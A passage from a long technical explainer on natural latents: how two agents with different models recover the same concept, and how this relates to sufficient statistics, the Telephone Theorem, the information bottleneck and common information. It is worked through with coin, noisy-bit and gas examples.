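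The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Suppose X1 and X2 are the left and right halves of a container of gas. Alice describes the gas by its temperature, and Bob tracks every molecule in the left half. Bob's description is a mediator because it is X1 itself, and it fixes the temperature almost exactly. But Alice can't recover the state of each of Bob's molecules from the temperature.

Anyone who sees X1 and knows f1 can compute Alice's latent, which is f1(X1). But Theorem 1 also applies when Bob has forgotten the data and kept only his latent, so the result is not trivial. In the exact case, he can apply f1 to any value of X1 that his latent allows and always get the same answer. He still has to learn f1. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents, and over which parts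 of the world.

They hope scientists can use the guarantee to check which of their own concepts will survive a change of theory. One of their examples is a system that almost certainly conserves part of its state over a long interval and scrambles the rest. Gas in a sealed, insulated container is roughly like this, with energy as the conserved part. The conserved part is an approximate natural latent between the starting and ending states. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about both states and explains everything they have in common must then contain the conserved quantity in some form.

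Wentworth and Lorell also mention general relativity, which has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. This case fits the theorems less neatly, because they assume that the two agents make identical predictions, and Newton's predictions are only very close to Einstein's.

The theorems show that Quine's museum picture is roughly right for natural latents, because the distinctions are fixed and agents differ only in how they label them. Quine's problem remains for all other latents. But Alice and Bob already have a lot in common, since they divide the data in the same way and make the same predictions about it.

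The theorems also don't answer one of Quine's questions. In an example from *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can't tell whether the word means a rabbit or a set of undetached rabbit parts. Whenever one is present, so is the other, so a variable for rabbits and a variable for undetached rabbit parts always have matching values. Under the theorems, they are the same latent. A natural latent could ensure that the linguist and the speaker sort situations the same way, but it couldn't determine which of the two the word refers to.

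### Coin flips and noisy copies

To show how large the errors are, Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a biased coin. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is heads if most flips were heads and tails if most were tails, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator.

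The median of the first batch is nearly a redund. Carol can compute it from the first batch without error, and the second batch will almost always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. Summing over all possible numbers of heads in the two batches, Wentworth and Lorell find that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This covers about 6% of the possible biases, and Carol has roughly 1 bit of uncertainty in those cases, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

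With a mediation error of zero and redundancy errors of at most 0.058 bits, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound counts 0.058 twice, but the redundancy error for the first batch is zero, so counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, which is fairly close to the theorem's bound.

However, the median isn't a natural latent, because it isn't a mediator. If most of the first 1,000 flips were heads, the bias could still be 0.6 or 0.9, so the exact number of heads would help Carol predict the second batch. The two batches share about 3.9 bits, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. If she instead divided the possible proportions of heads into ten equal ranges and recorded which one the first batch fell in, only about 1 bit would be left unexplained. But two batches fall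 in different ranges more often than they have different medians, so the redundancy error would rise to about 0.44 bits.

A hidden bit is easier to handle, because an observer has only two values to tell apart. Let X1 and X2 be two batches of nine noisy copies of S, as in the earlier example of bundling, so that S is an exact mediator between them. The majority in a batch is wrong only if at least five of its nine copies are, which happens with probability

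126 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^4 + 84 × 0.1^6 × 0.9^3 + 36 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^2 + 9 × 0.1^8 × 0.9 + 0.1^9 ≈ 0.0009

If an observer can guess a bit with an error rate of 0.0009, her remaining uncertainty about it is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability. So H(S | X1) and H(S | X2) are each at most 0.0103 bits. By Theorem 1, any exact mediator between the batches determines S to within about 0.021 bits.

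With one copy in each batch, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.94 bits. Since S has only 1 bit of entropy, this hardly restricts Bob, and W is one of the mediators he could use. With nine copies in each batch, Bob would know S almost exactly whether he used S itself, a list of all eighteen readings, or anything in between.

For a discrete variable, such as a bit, low conditional entropy means that some function gives the right value with high probability, because the chance that an observer's best guess is wrong is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that this may not hold for other variables. S is discrete, so whatever exact mediator Bob uses, his best guess at S will be wrong at most about 1% of the time.

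### A version without probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extends the theorem to agents who compress their data instead of assigning probabilities to them. It replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of bits. A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal reasoner that favours short programs as explanations of its data. Nobody could build one, because no general method can find the shortest program for every string.

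In the essay's story, a customer in a foreign bar points to someone else's drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, then serves the kind of drink the customer expected. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by strength, the customer might have wanted a blue drink and got a pink one with the same amount of alcohol. As in the argument about toddlers and apples, two gestures can't rule out every such misunderstanding, so the customer and the bartender must already sort drinks in much the same way.

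The essay treats each drink as a string of bits. A string Λ is a mediator if Λ, plus a separate string of details for each drink, is close to the shortest description of all the drinks. Anything that two drinks have in common must then be in Λ, because describing it twice would waste bits. A string Λ' is a redund if, for each drink taken alone, Λ' plus some details is close to the shortest description of that drink. Λ' can therefore contain only what every drink has in common. The theorem is that a short program can compute Λ' from Λ, with an error that grows only logarithmically with the complexity of the data. The proof uses the same diagram as before, with complexity in place of entropy.

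Suppose the drinks fall into kinds, so that drinks of the same kind share information and drinks of different kinds share none. If the customer and the bartender both look for kinds like these, they will find the same ones, because whether two drinks share information determines whether they belong together. By the theorem, their natural latents within each kind are equivalent. When the customer points to a drink, the bartender can identify its kind and make another drink that differs only in details the customer would regard as noise.

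The story assumes that both inductors already divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which the essay calls its "most egregious simplification". It also requires different kinds of drink to have nothing in common, although wine and beer are both liquids that contain alcohol. The essay answers that both inductors start with the same background knowledge, so they count only information beyond it.

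The essay doesn't prove that suitable strings exist for any particular set of data. A reader suggested constructing an example by choosing a complicated program as Λ, running it on long random strings, and treating the outputs as the drinks. The reader expected Λ to be a natural latent of the outputs with high probability, but gave no proof.

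## How is this related to sufficient statistics?

Ronald Fisher introduced sufficient statistics, the statistician's version of the smallest mediator, in the early 1920s. A statistic is any function of the data, such as an average or a maximum. It is sufficient for an unknown parameter θ if someone who knows the statistic learns nothing more about θ from the rest of the data.

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and six of ten tosses come up heads. Each sequence with six heads has probability θ^6 (1 − θ)^4, and there are 210 such sequences. Given six heads, each sequence therefore has probability 1/210, whatever θ is. Once we know the number of heads, the order of the tosses gives no further evidence about θ, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for θ.

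The usual test is the Fisher–Neyman factorisation. A statistic T(x) is sufficient if and only if

P(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) × h(x)

where h does not depend on θ, and g depends on the data only through T(x). For n tosses with k heads, g is θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) and h is 1. When a Bayesian updates on the data, h cancels, so her conclusions about θ depend only on T(x).

The full sequence of tosses is also sufficient, just as the complete list of observables is always a mediator. So is the pair of head counts for the first five and last five tosses. The total number of heads can be computed from either. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. Two data sets have the same minimal statistic exactly when the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every θ. For sequences with k and k' heads, this ratio is (θ/(1 − θ))^(k − k'), which varies with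 θ unless k = k', so the number of heads is minimal.

### From parameters to observables

Natural latents involve two observables and no parameter, so let X2 take the place of θ. A function T(X1) is a sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 if

P(X2 | X1) = P(X2 | T(X1))

This means X1 and X2 are independent given T(X1). So a sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 is a mediator computable from X1 alone.

The minimal one is the function that takes each value of X1 to the predictions it supports:

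f1(x1) = P(X2 | X1 = x1)

The function f1 maps each value of X1 to a distribution over X2, and all that matters is which values of X1 map to the same distribution. f1 is sufficient because once we know f1(X1), also knowing X1 doesn't improve our prediction of X2. To see that it is minimal, take any other sufficient statistic T, and suppose that T(a) = T(b). Then P(X2 | a) = P(X2 | T(a)) = P(X2 | T(b)) = P(X2 | b), so f1(a) = f1(b). T therefore determines f1.

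In the shared-bit example, where X1 = (B, N1) and X2 = (B, N2), if X1 is 00 or 01, X2 is equally likely to be 00 or 01. If X1 is 10 or 11, X2 is equally likely to be 10 or 11. The minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 is therefore B.

For discrete observables, such a statistic always exists, although most distributions have no minimal latent. This is because f1 only has to be minimal among the sufficient functions of X1, while a minimal latent's information must be contained in every mediator, including X2.

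### Sufficient in both directions

An exact natural latent Λ is the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 and also of X2 for X1. This follows from the two conditions Wentworth and Lorell impose. Because Λ is a natural latent, Λ = g1(X1) = g2(X2) for some functions g1 and g2.

Mediation makes Λ sufficient. Since x1 determines Λ, adding g1(x1) to what the observer knows changes nothing, and once she knows Λ, X1 tells her nothing about X2:

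P(X2 | x1) = P(X2 | x1, Λ = g1(x1)) = P(X2 | Λ = g1(x1))

Redundancy makes Λ minimal. Let a and b be different values of Λ. If Λ = a, then g2(X2) = a, and if Λ = b, then g2(X2) = b. No value of X2 satisfies both, so the distributions P(X2 | Λ = a) and P(X2 | Λ = b) have disjoint supports, meaning that no outcome has positive probability under both. The distributions therefore differ, so f1 takes different values when Λ = a and when Λ = b. This makes Λ the same as f1 except for the labels. The same argument works with X1 and X2 swapped.

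Conversely, if the minimal statistics for the two directions, f1(X1) and f2(X2), always match after relabelling, their common value is a natural latent.

A minimal sufficient statistic separates two values of X1 if they lead to even slightly different predictions. A natural latent must also satisfy redundancy, and the proof shows that any two values it separates must then lead to predictions with no outcome in common.

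The noisy copies of the bit S fail this test. If X1 = 0, then X2 is 0 with probability 0.82, and if X1 = 1, then X2 is 0 with probability 0.18. These predictions differ, so the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 is X1 itself. By the same reasoning, the minimal sufficient statistic of X2 for X1 is X2. Both are mediators, but neither copy determines the other. S isn't a sufficient statistic in either direction, because it isn't a function of either copy. It corresponds to the parameter θ, and the copies correspond to the data.

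As the bundles get larger, the statistics match the parameter more closely. If X1 and X2 each contain nine noisy copies of S, the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 is the number of ones in X1, which has ten possible values. Nine ones make the probability that S = 1 about 0.999999997, and seven ones make it about 0.99998. An exact sufficient statistic must distinguish these cases, even though the difference hardly affects any prediction. S is an approximate natural latent of these bundles and has only two values. The information bottleneck similarly relaxes sufficiency by letting a summary lose a little predictive information in order to be smaller.

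### Latents that symmetry guarantees

In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti showed that one kind of symmetry, exchangeability, guarantees a mediator. A sequence of observables is exchangeable for an observer if reordering the values never changes the probability she gives them. For example, she might think that all sequences of n coin tosses with k heads are equally likely, without believing that the coin has a true bias. By de Finetti's theorem, if an infinite sequence is exchangeable, the observables are independent and identically distributed given some latent variable Λ. For coin tosses, Λ is the long-run proportion of heads, and the probability of a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads is the average of Λ^k (1 − Λ)^(n − k) over the observer's uncertainty about Λ.

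She could also recover Λ from part of the sequence. The odd-numbered tosses have the same long-run proportion of heads as the even-numbered ones, so Λ is an exact natural latent if X1 is all the odd-numbered tosses and X2 is all the even-numbered ones. A finite batch, such as Carol's thousand tosses, gives only an estimate of Λ.

The theorem can fail for finite sequences. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn that contains one red and one black ball. Red then black is as likely as black then red, so the draws are exchangeable, but their colors never match. If the draws were independent and identically distributed given some Λ, they would match at least half the time. The draws are negatively correlated, and Suppes and colleagues had already shown that a negative correlation rules out a similar kind of mediator.

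If we treat trees as an infinite exchangeable sequence, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that some variable makes them independent. That variable is the long-run frequency of every kind of tree, which is a reasonable interpretation of "general facts about trees". But the theorem doesn't limit the variable's size, so it could be enormous.

Many observables aren't exchangeable. The essay *KPD is a weak obstruction* (KPD is a theorem about sufficient statistics, described below) gives the example of a picture of a cat. Shuffling the pixels makes it impossible to tell whether the picture showed a cat.

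### The past and the future

When the order of the observables matters, X1 can be the past and X2 the future. In computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s, two pasts belong to the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after either one. The causal state is therefore the same as f1. In 2001, Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future. Any other states that predict the future equally well must carry at least as much information about the past.

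Whether a causal state is also a natural latent depends on the process. Suppose a machine prints the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, on every other step and prints 0 on the steps in between. An observer can work out which steps are the tosses from a long enough stretch of either the past or the future, because ones appear only on those steps. Given which steps are the tosses, the past and the future are independent, so the causal state is a natural latent.

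The row of instruments that each miscopy their neighbour's bit 10% of the time can also be treated as a sequence in time. The latest bit is all that matters for predicting the future, so it is the causal state. Similarly, the first bit of the future is all that matters for reconstructing the past. These two bits disagree 10% of the time, so there is no exact natural latent. Causal states still work for forecasting, where only one direction matters, but a concept that different observers can recover from different parts of the data has to work in both directions.

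### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem concerns what happens to a sufficient statistic along a chain of such steps. Its name comes from the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2, … the later ones, each of which depends only on the one before it. The minimal sufficient statistic of Mn for the original message is

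fn(Mn) = P(M0 | Mn)

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, gave a formal proof that fn(Mn) converges in probability to some fixed random variable as n increases. The messages may be discrete or have probability densities. The argument begins with the information I(M0;Mn), which can only fall as n increases and can never fall below zero. It must level off, so the amount that each further step loses must approach zero. That amount is

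I(M0;Mn) − I(M0;Mn+1) = I(M0;Mn | Mn+1)

Once the information about the original message M0 lost between Mn and Mn+1 is tiny, a player who hears Mn+1 would learn almost nothing more about M0 from also hearing Mn. The two messages therefore support almost the same conclusions about M0, so fn(Mn) ≈ fn+1(Mn+1).

The row of instruments is a chain of this kind if each also passes along a second bit without errors. After ten steps, an observer who reads 1 for the first bit assigns a probability of 0.55 that it was originally 1. After twenty steps, the probability is 0.506. She is always certain of the second bit. In the limit, fn(Mn) depends only on the second bit, which is the conserved quantity.

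*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* applies the theorem to physics by treating each message as a Markov blanket, a boundary that makes its inside independent of its outside. The layers of air around a hot toaster form a series of such boundaries, and so do the states of a gas in a closed box at successive moments. Collisions between the gas molecules quickly amplify tiny uncertainties about their positions and velocities, so information about these soon becomes useless for prediction. But the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Wentworth argues that this is why physicists describe a gas by these quantities, or equivalently by its temperature, density and pressure.

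Quantities that carry information over long distances need not match exactly at any finite step. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new piece. Each cut adds an independent random error, typically about 1 millimetre. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces. Their average length differs from the next round's average by about 0.02 millimetres, and the two are almost never equal. The averages still preserve the original length to within about a millimetre, however many rounds follow. In their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Chan and colleagues use this kind of example to correct the common misreading of the theorem that only exact constraints carry information into the limit.

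They also object that most useful concepts apply at limited distances. A rotating gear's speed helps someone a few feet away make predictions, but not someone in another galaxy. The theorem covers only the limit and doesn't establish whether there are distinct levels of abstraction as distance grows or a gradual loss of detail. Wentworth agreed that finite distances matter and said he had been working on them.

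The summary also depends on the choice of M0 and the chain leading away from it, so one system can have many summaries. This is partly why Wentworth turned to redundancy in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, where he aims to recover the same high-level information without needing a different summary for each pair of variables.

### Summaries of bounded size

None of these results limits the size of the summary. In some families of distributions, however, a sufficient statistic stays small however much data there is. In these exponential families, which Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, notes include the binomial and normal distributions, the probability of a single observation has the form

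P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) × exp(U(θ) · g(x)) × h(x)

Here g(x) is a fixed list of features of the observation, U(θ) assigns a weight to each feature, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of n independent observations adds up their features, so the totals are sufficient. For a normal distribution the features are x and x², so two totals are enough for any number of observations.

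Gas molecules are a physical example. At temperature T, the probability density of their velocities is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is their total kinetic energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. E is therefore sufficient for the temperature, even though it is a single number and the full list of velocities has three numbers per molecule. The relative error in estimating the temperature from N molecules is about √(2/(3N)). A cubic millimetre of gas at ordinary pressure has about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules, so the error is about five parts in a billion, or less than two millionths of a degree at room temperature.

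Let X1 and X2 be two such chunks of gas, far enough apart to be independent given the temperature. The minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 is the kinetic energy of X1, and that of X2 for X1 is the kinetic energy of X2. The two energies imply almost exactly the same temperature, so Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent. As with Carol's coin, rounding the two temperatures would make them match more often but would also discard some of the information they share.

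The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem (KPD), which three mathematicians found independently in the 1930s, shows that essentially only exponential families have a sufficient statistic of fixed dimension. It assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed, and that the range of possible values doesn't depend on θ. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, isn't an exponential family, and its minimal sufficient statistic is the entire data set apart from the order. The condition on the range is needed because, for numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, the largest one is sufficient even though the family isn't exponential.

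Cook (2020), in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, explains that the statistician Persi Diaconis called this result a paradox because modern statistics uses far richer classes of distribution. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, proved a similar result for discrete data. Outside the exponential families, there is an infinite set of data on which any sufficient statistic discards nothing except the order of the observations.

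A summary's dimension has a clear meaning here only if the summary is smooth. Otherwise, it could combine two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, turning 0.12 and 0.34 into 0.1324, and two dimensions would count as one. Pitman and Koopman assumed that the probability density was differentiable, according to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971). Wentworth makes a similar assumption in *The Additive Summary Equation*, which contains the main step of his generalisation.

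That generalisation no longer requires the observables to be independent or identically distributed. It assumes that they are continuous, and that their distribution given the parameters Θ is a product of terms that each involve only a few observables. This is what one would expect if each part of a physical system interacts directly only with its neighbours. It also assumes that some summary with D components, far fewer than the number of observables, is sufficient for Θ. The distribution must then have the form

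P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) × exp(U(Θ) · Σ gi) × h × (exceptional terms)

where each gi depends on a few neighbouring observables, the sum has at most D components, and h doesn't depend on Θ. Only the exceptional terms can depend on Θ in some other way. Chan and colleagues proved this version formally, apart from some regularity conditions that they left to be clarified.

The proof compares the log-probability of the data under each value of Θ with its log-probability under a fixed reference value. These differences form a long list of numbers, each a sum of local terms. Since D components are enough to determine the whole list, small changes in the data can move it in at most D independent directions. Wentworth picks at most D observables whose changes cover all the available directions at some value of the data. Their effects depend only on their own values and those of their neighbours, so he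 holds all of these fixed. The remaining observables can then move the list only in the same directions, so at most D totals capture their influence. The exceptions come from the fixed observables and the terms that involve them.

If the observables are independent given Θ, at most D of them can depart from the exponential form. If instead each has at most k others in its Markov blanket, fewer than k²D can. For example, with a million observables, a ten-component summary (D = 10) and k = 6, fewer than 360 observables could depart from the form.

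*KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that the original theorem assumes too much, because an observer can summarise data without treating them as independent. If the order of the data doesn't affect her conclusions, she can record their sum, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on, and keep only the first few totals. But the first n totals determine n numbers apart from their order, so she only compresses the data by dropping some totals. That is harmless only if the dropped totals don't affect her conclusions, and the fact that order doesn't matter isn't enough to ensure this.

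Wentworth wanted the exponential form because it would make abstractions practical to store. If a chair consists of 100 patches of wood with ten possible states each, storing the full joint distribution takes about 10^100 numbers, but storing an exponential family takes only its features and their weights. He hoped to show that the information a large system stores redundantly always leads to this form. Chan and colleagues report that his proof was wrong and that he gave an 80% chance that the whole statement was false.

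### Does the summary have to be small?

The first claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that the information relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. Wentworth once wrote that this claim was "basically proven", but added that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Elsewhere he cited the Telephone Theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary.

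Chan and colleagues reply that the theorem has no such consequence, because it also applies to a chain that loses no information. If every player passes on a perfect copy of an encyclopedia, the conserved quantity is the whole encyclopedia. The generalised KPD theorem doesn't establish the consequence either, because it assumes a small summary and derives only the form of the distribution.

Wentworth largely accepted the criticism, saying he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. Examples from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, and he now thought this was arguably false in general. Chan and colleagues do believe that the universe has small summaries at large distances, but they base this on intuition and examples such as the gas. A box of gas has a short description because its dynamics conserve only a few quantities. Neither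 theorem can establish whether trees or dogs have equally short descriptions.

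## How is it related to the information bottleneck and to common information?

A summary smaller than the minimal sufficient statistic loses some predictive information. The information bottleneck is a method for choosing what to lose. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method*, using speech as an example. A transcript has far less entropy than a recording but keeps all the words. The standard theory of lossy compression can find such a summary only if someone first specifies a penalty for each possible error, and nobody knows the right penalties for speech. Tishby and colleagues replaced the penalties with a target, a second variable that the summary should help to predict. The best summary of a recording keeps the words if the target is the words spoken, and features of the voice if the target is the speaker's identity.

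Let X1 be the data, X2 the target and T the summary. The method computes T from X1 alone, possibly with some added randomness, and chooses the probabilities P(T | X1) that minimise

I(X1;T) − β I(T;X2)

I(X1;T) is the size of the summary, and I(T;X2) is the information it gives about the target. The user chooses β, and a detail is worth keeping if it adds fewer than β bits to the summary's size for each bit of information it adds about the target.

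### The trade-off curve

Each size has a most predictive summary. A graph of that summary's predictive information against its size starts at zero, rises more and more slowly, and levels off at I(X1;X2), because no summary of X1 can predict X2 better than X1 does. Each β corresponds to the point where the curve's slope is 1/β.

For the two noisy copies of S, the best summary of X1 is always a further noisy copy of X1, and β determines how noisy:

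| β | Chance that T differs from X1 | Bits about X1 | Bits about X2 | Bits X1 and X2 share given T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.44 or less | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2.68 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 3.04 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4.87 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0 |

When β is small, the best summary is a constant. T gets all its information about X2 through X1, so it can't have more information about X2 than about X1. A β of 1 or less therefore never justifies keeping any detail. With noisy data the threshold is higher. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, relate it to the slope of the curve at the origin. For the noisy copies this slope is the square of their correlation, 0.64² ≈ 0.41, so the threshold is 1/0.41 ≈ 2.44. The slope can't exceed 1, although Tishby and colleagues had written that it is infinite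 at the origin.

Wu and colleagues also saw the threshold in trained networks. They took images of handwritten zeros and ones, flipped 20% of the labels, and trained networks on a version of the bottleneck objective. The networks did no better than random guessing when β was below 3.25, and their accuracy rose sharply just above that value. With much noisier labels, the threshold could be around 500.

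### The equations for the best summary

At the minimum, a small change in P(t | x1) leaves the objective unchanged. Tishby and colleagues work out this condition and get

P(t | x1) = (P(t) / Z(x1)) × 2^(−β D)

where D is the KL divergence D(P(X2 | x1)‖P(X2 | t)), in bits, and Z(x1) makes the probabilities add up to 1. D measures how badly the predictions of t stand in for the predictions of x1. The method therefore assigns x1 mostly to values of T that are common and that support similar predictions. Nobody has to choose KL divergence as the measure of error, because it follows from the objective.

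The formula isn't yet a solution, because P(t) and P(X2 | t) depend on the assignment:

P(t) = Σ P(x1) P(t | x1)

P(x2 | t) = Σ P(x2 | x1) P(t | x1) P(x1) / P(t)

Both sums run over the values of X1. All three equations must hold at the same time, which is why Tishby and colleagues call them self-consistent. A constant T satisfies them for every β, so a summary can satisfy them without being the best one.

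The row of the table with β = 3.04 provides a check. The probability that X2 = 1 is 0.82 given X1 = 1, 0.756 given T = 1, and 0.244 given T = 0. The divergence between the prediction of X2 from X1 = 1 and the prediction from T is 0.017 bits for T = 1 and 1.061 bits for T = 0. The difference is 1.044 bits, and 2^(3.04 × 1.044) is about 9, so when X1 = 1, T is nine times as likely to be 1 as 0, which matches the 10% chance of a flip.

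As β grows, the factor 2^(−β D) shrinks faster for any mismatch in predictions. If T has enough values, then in the limit the method assigns x1 only to values of T with exactly the same predictions, so two values of X1 can share a value of T only if they make the same predictions about X2. Several values of T may have identical predictions, but the probabilities of picking each one among them don't depend on x1, so the pick carries no information about X1. Apart from this randomness, T is the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connects the method to causal states, which are this same statistic when X1 is the past and X2 the future.

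According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, the information bottleneck was developed because most distributions lack an exact minimal sufficient statistic. But one always exists for discrete data, so the difficulty there is that it may be no smaller than the data, as with the noisy copies.

### Why a bottleneck summary is not a hidden variable

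Tishby and colleagues warn in a footnote that T is not a hidden variable in a model of the data. T doesn't have to make X1 and X2 independent, as a hidden variable would. It only has to be independent of X2 given X1, and it always is because the method computes T from X1.

In the noisy-copies example with β = 3.04, T and S each differ from X1 10% of the time, so comparing them with X1 alone wouldn't distinguish them. But S differs from X2 10% of the time, while T differs from X2 24.4% of the time because it adds its own errors to those already in the copies. S therefore gives 0.53 bits about X2, and T gives 0.20. The copies still share 0.12 bits given T, so T isn't a mediator. In this example, a bottleneck summary makes the copies independent only when β is infinite and T is X1.

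A bottleneck also depends on which observable is compressed. Suppose X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a report of it that goes missing half the time. They share 0.5 bits. A summary of X1 that keeps all of this information has to keep X1 itself, which takes 1 bit. A summary of X2 that keeps all of it has to distinguish "0", "1" and "missing", which takes 1.5 bits. A natural latent doesn't depend on the order of the observables, and it doesn't require choosing β. But it may not exist, whereas the bottleneck objective always has a minimum if the observables have finitely many values.

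If an exact natural latent Λ does exist, the bottleneck finds it. Λ is a function of both observables and explains everything they share, so I(T;X2) = I(T;Λ), and the objective becomes

(1 − β) I(T;Λ) + I(T;X1 | Λ)

For any β above 1, the best T determines Λ and contains nothing else about X1. The trade-off curve is a straight line of slope 1 up to H(Λ) bits and flat after that. The corner is at the same place whichever observable the method summarises, so neither the direction nor the exact value of β matters.

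Without such a corner, an account of concepts based on the bottleneck has to explain where the target and β come from. They might reflect what a person needs to predict and how much she can remember, and researchers have fitted β to the way people name colours. The natural latent conditions avoid such choices only when they hold exactly, because anyone who accepts approximate natural latents has to decide how much error to allow.

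### Two measures of what observables share

A natural latent is both the largest redund and the smallest mediator. In the 1970s, information theorists defined a measure for each and called both measures "common information". *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) introduces the subject with two sets of pictures, one of airplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. Intuitively, the common information is the number of bits needed to describe the sky.

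Peter Gács and János Körner proposed their measure in 1973. It is the entropy of the largest redund:

C_GK = max H(f1(X1)), over all functions f1 and f2 with f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1

Aaron Wyner proposed his in 1975. It is the least information that a mediator can carry about the observables:

C_W = min I(Λ;X1,X2), over all Λ with I(X1;X2 | Λ) = 0

Mutual information always lies between them:

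C_GK ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C_W

If f1(X1) always equals f2(X2), the observables share at least the entropy of the matching value, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because a mediator must contain all the information the observables share.

Gács and Körner studied a practical problem in which one person sees a long series of independent draws of X1 and another sees the matching draws of X2. Without communicating, each writes down a string, and the two strings must almost certainly match. Gács and Körner proved that the strings can contain at most C_GK bits per draw, however long the series is. For the noisy copies, C_GK is zero. This is consistent with the majorities of the bundles of nine copies nearly always matching, because all the copies in a bundle measure the same S. Here every draw has a new S, so a longer series doesn't give either person another measurement of the same S.

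A delivery problem connects the two measures. A sender has to describe a long series of X1 to one person and the matching series of X2 to another, using a common message to both and a private message to each. Wyner showed that C_W is the length, per draw, of the shortest common message that lets the three messages total H(X1,X2) bits, the minimum possible. C_GK is the length of the longest common message that lets each person receive only the bits needed to describe his own series. For the noisy copies, Wyner's solution has a common message of 0.74 bits and private messages of 0.47 bits each, which add up to the joint entropy of 1.68 bits. But each person then receives 1.21 bits to learn a variable with 1 bit of entropy, which is 0.21 bits more than he needs.

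### When the measures coincide

The gaps between the three quantities correspond to the two conditions for a natural latent. Let U be the largest redund. Then

I(X1;X2) − C_GK = I(X1;X2 | U)

which is the mediation error of U. For any exact mediator Λ,

I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) = I(Λ;X1 | X2) + I(Λ;X2 | X1)

Each term on the right is the information that one observable adds about Λ once the other is known. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, use the equivalent result that C_W − I(X1;X2) is the smallest sum of these two terms over all exact mediators.

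By a classical theorem, if either measure equals the mutual information, so does the other. This happens exactly when X1 and X2 are independent given U, in which case U is an exact natural latent.

If U is a mediator, both gaps are zero. Its mediation error is zero by definition, and either observable determines U, so the other adds no information about it. Conversely, if C_GK equals the mutual information, U has zero mediation error and is therefore a mediator.

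The remaining case, where C_W equals the mutual information, takes more work. Some mediator Λ then satisfies

P(Λ | x1) = P(Λ | x1, x2) = P(Λ | x2)

for all values x1 and x2 that can occur together. As in Wentworth's proof that minimal latents require a table with separate blocks, this equation gives Λ the same probabilities throughout a block, and U is the label of the block. Λ is therefore related to the observables only through U and can't carry more than H(U) bits about them. That makes C_W at most C_GK, and since the mutual information lies between them, all three are equal.

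Yu and Tan credit Gács and Körner with the part of the theorem about Gács–Körner common information. Wang and colleagues credit the full set of equivalences to a paper that Rudolf Ahlswede and Körner gave at a Prague conference in 1974, and *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) cites a version printed in 2006. Information theorists therefore already knew the exact existence condition for natural latents. The theorem about mediators and redunds adds a reason to care about this condition by showing what it guarantees to observers with different models.

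One of Wang and colleagues' equivalent conditions seems weaker than redundancy. It requires a mediator Λ such that, once the first observable is known, the second adds no information about Λ, but neither observable has to determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent. In the exact case, by the argument above, such a Λ is U plus irrelevant randomness.

Wu and colleagues describe a variant of the information bottleneck that aims for "Minimum Necessary Information", where I(X1;T), I(T;X2) and I(X1;X2) are all equal, and they note that some data sets can't reach this point. A T that satisfies these equalities is an exact stochastic natural latent, so the data sets that can reach this point are precisely those with an exact natural latent.

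### What the numbers imply about S

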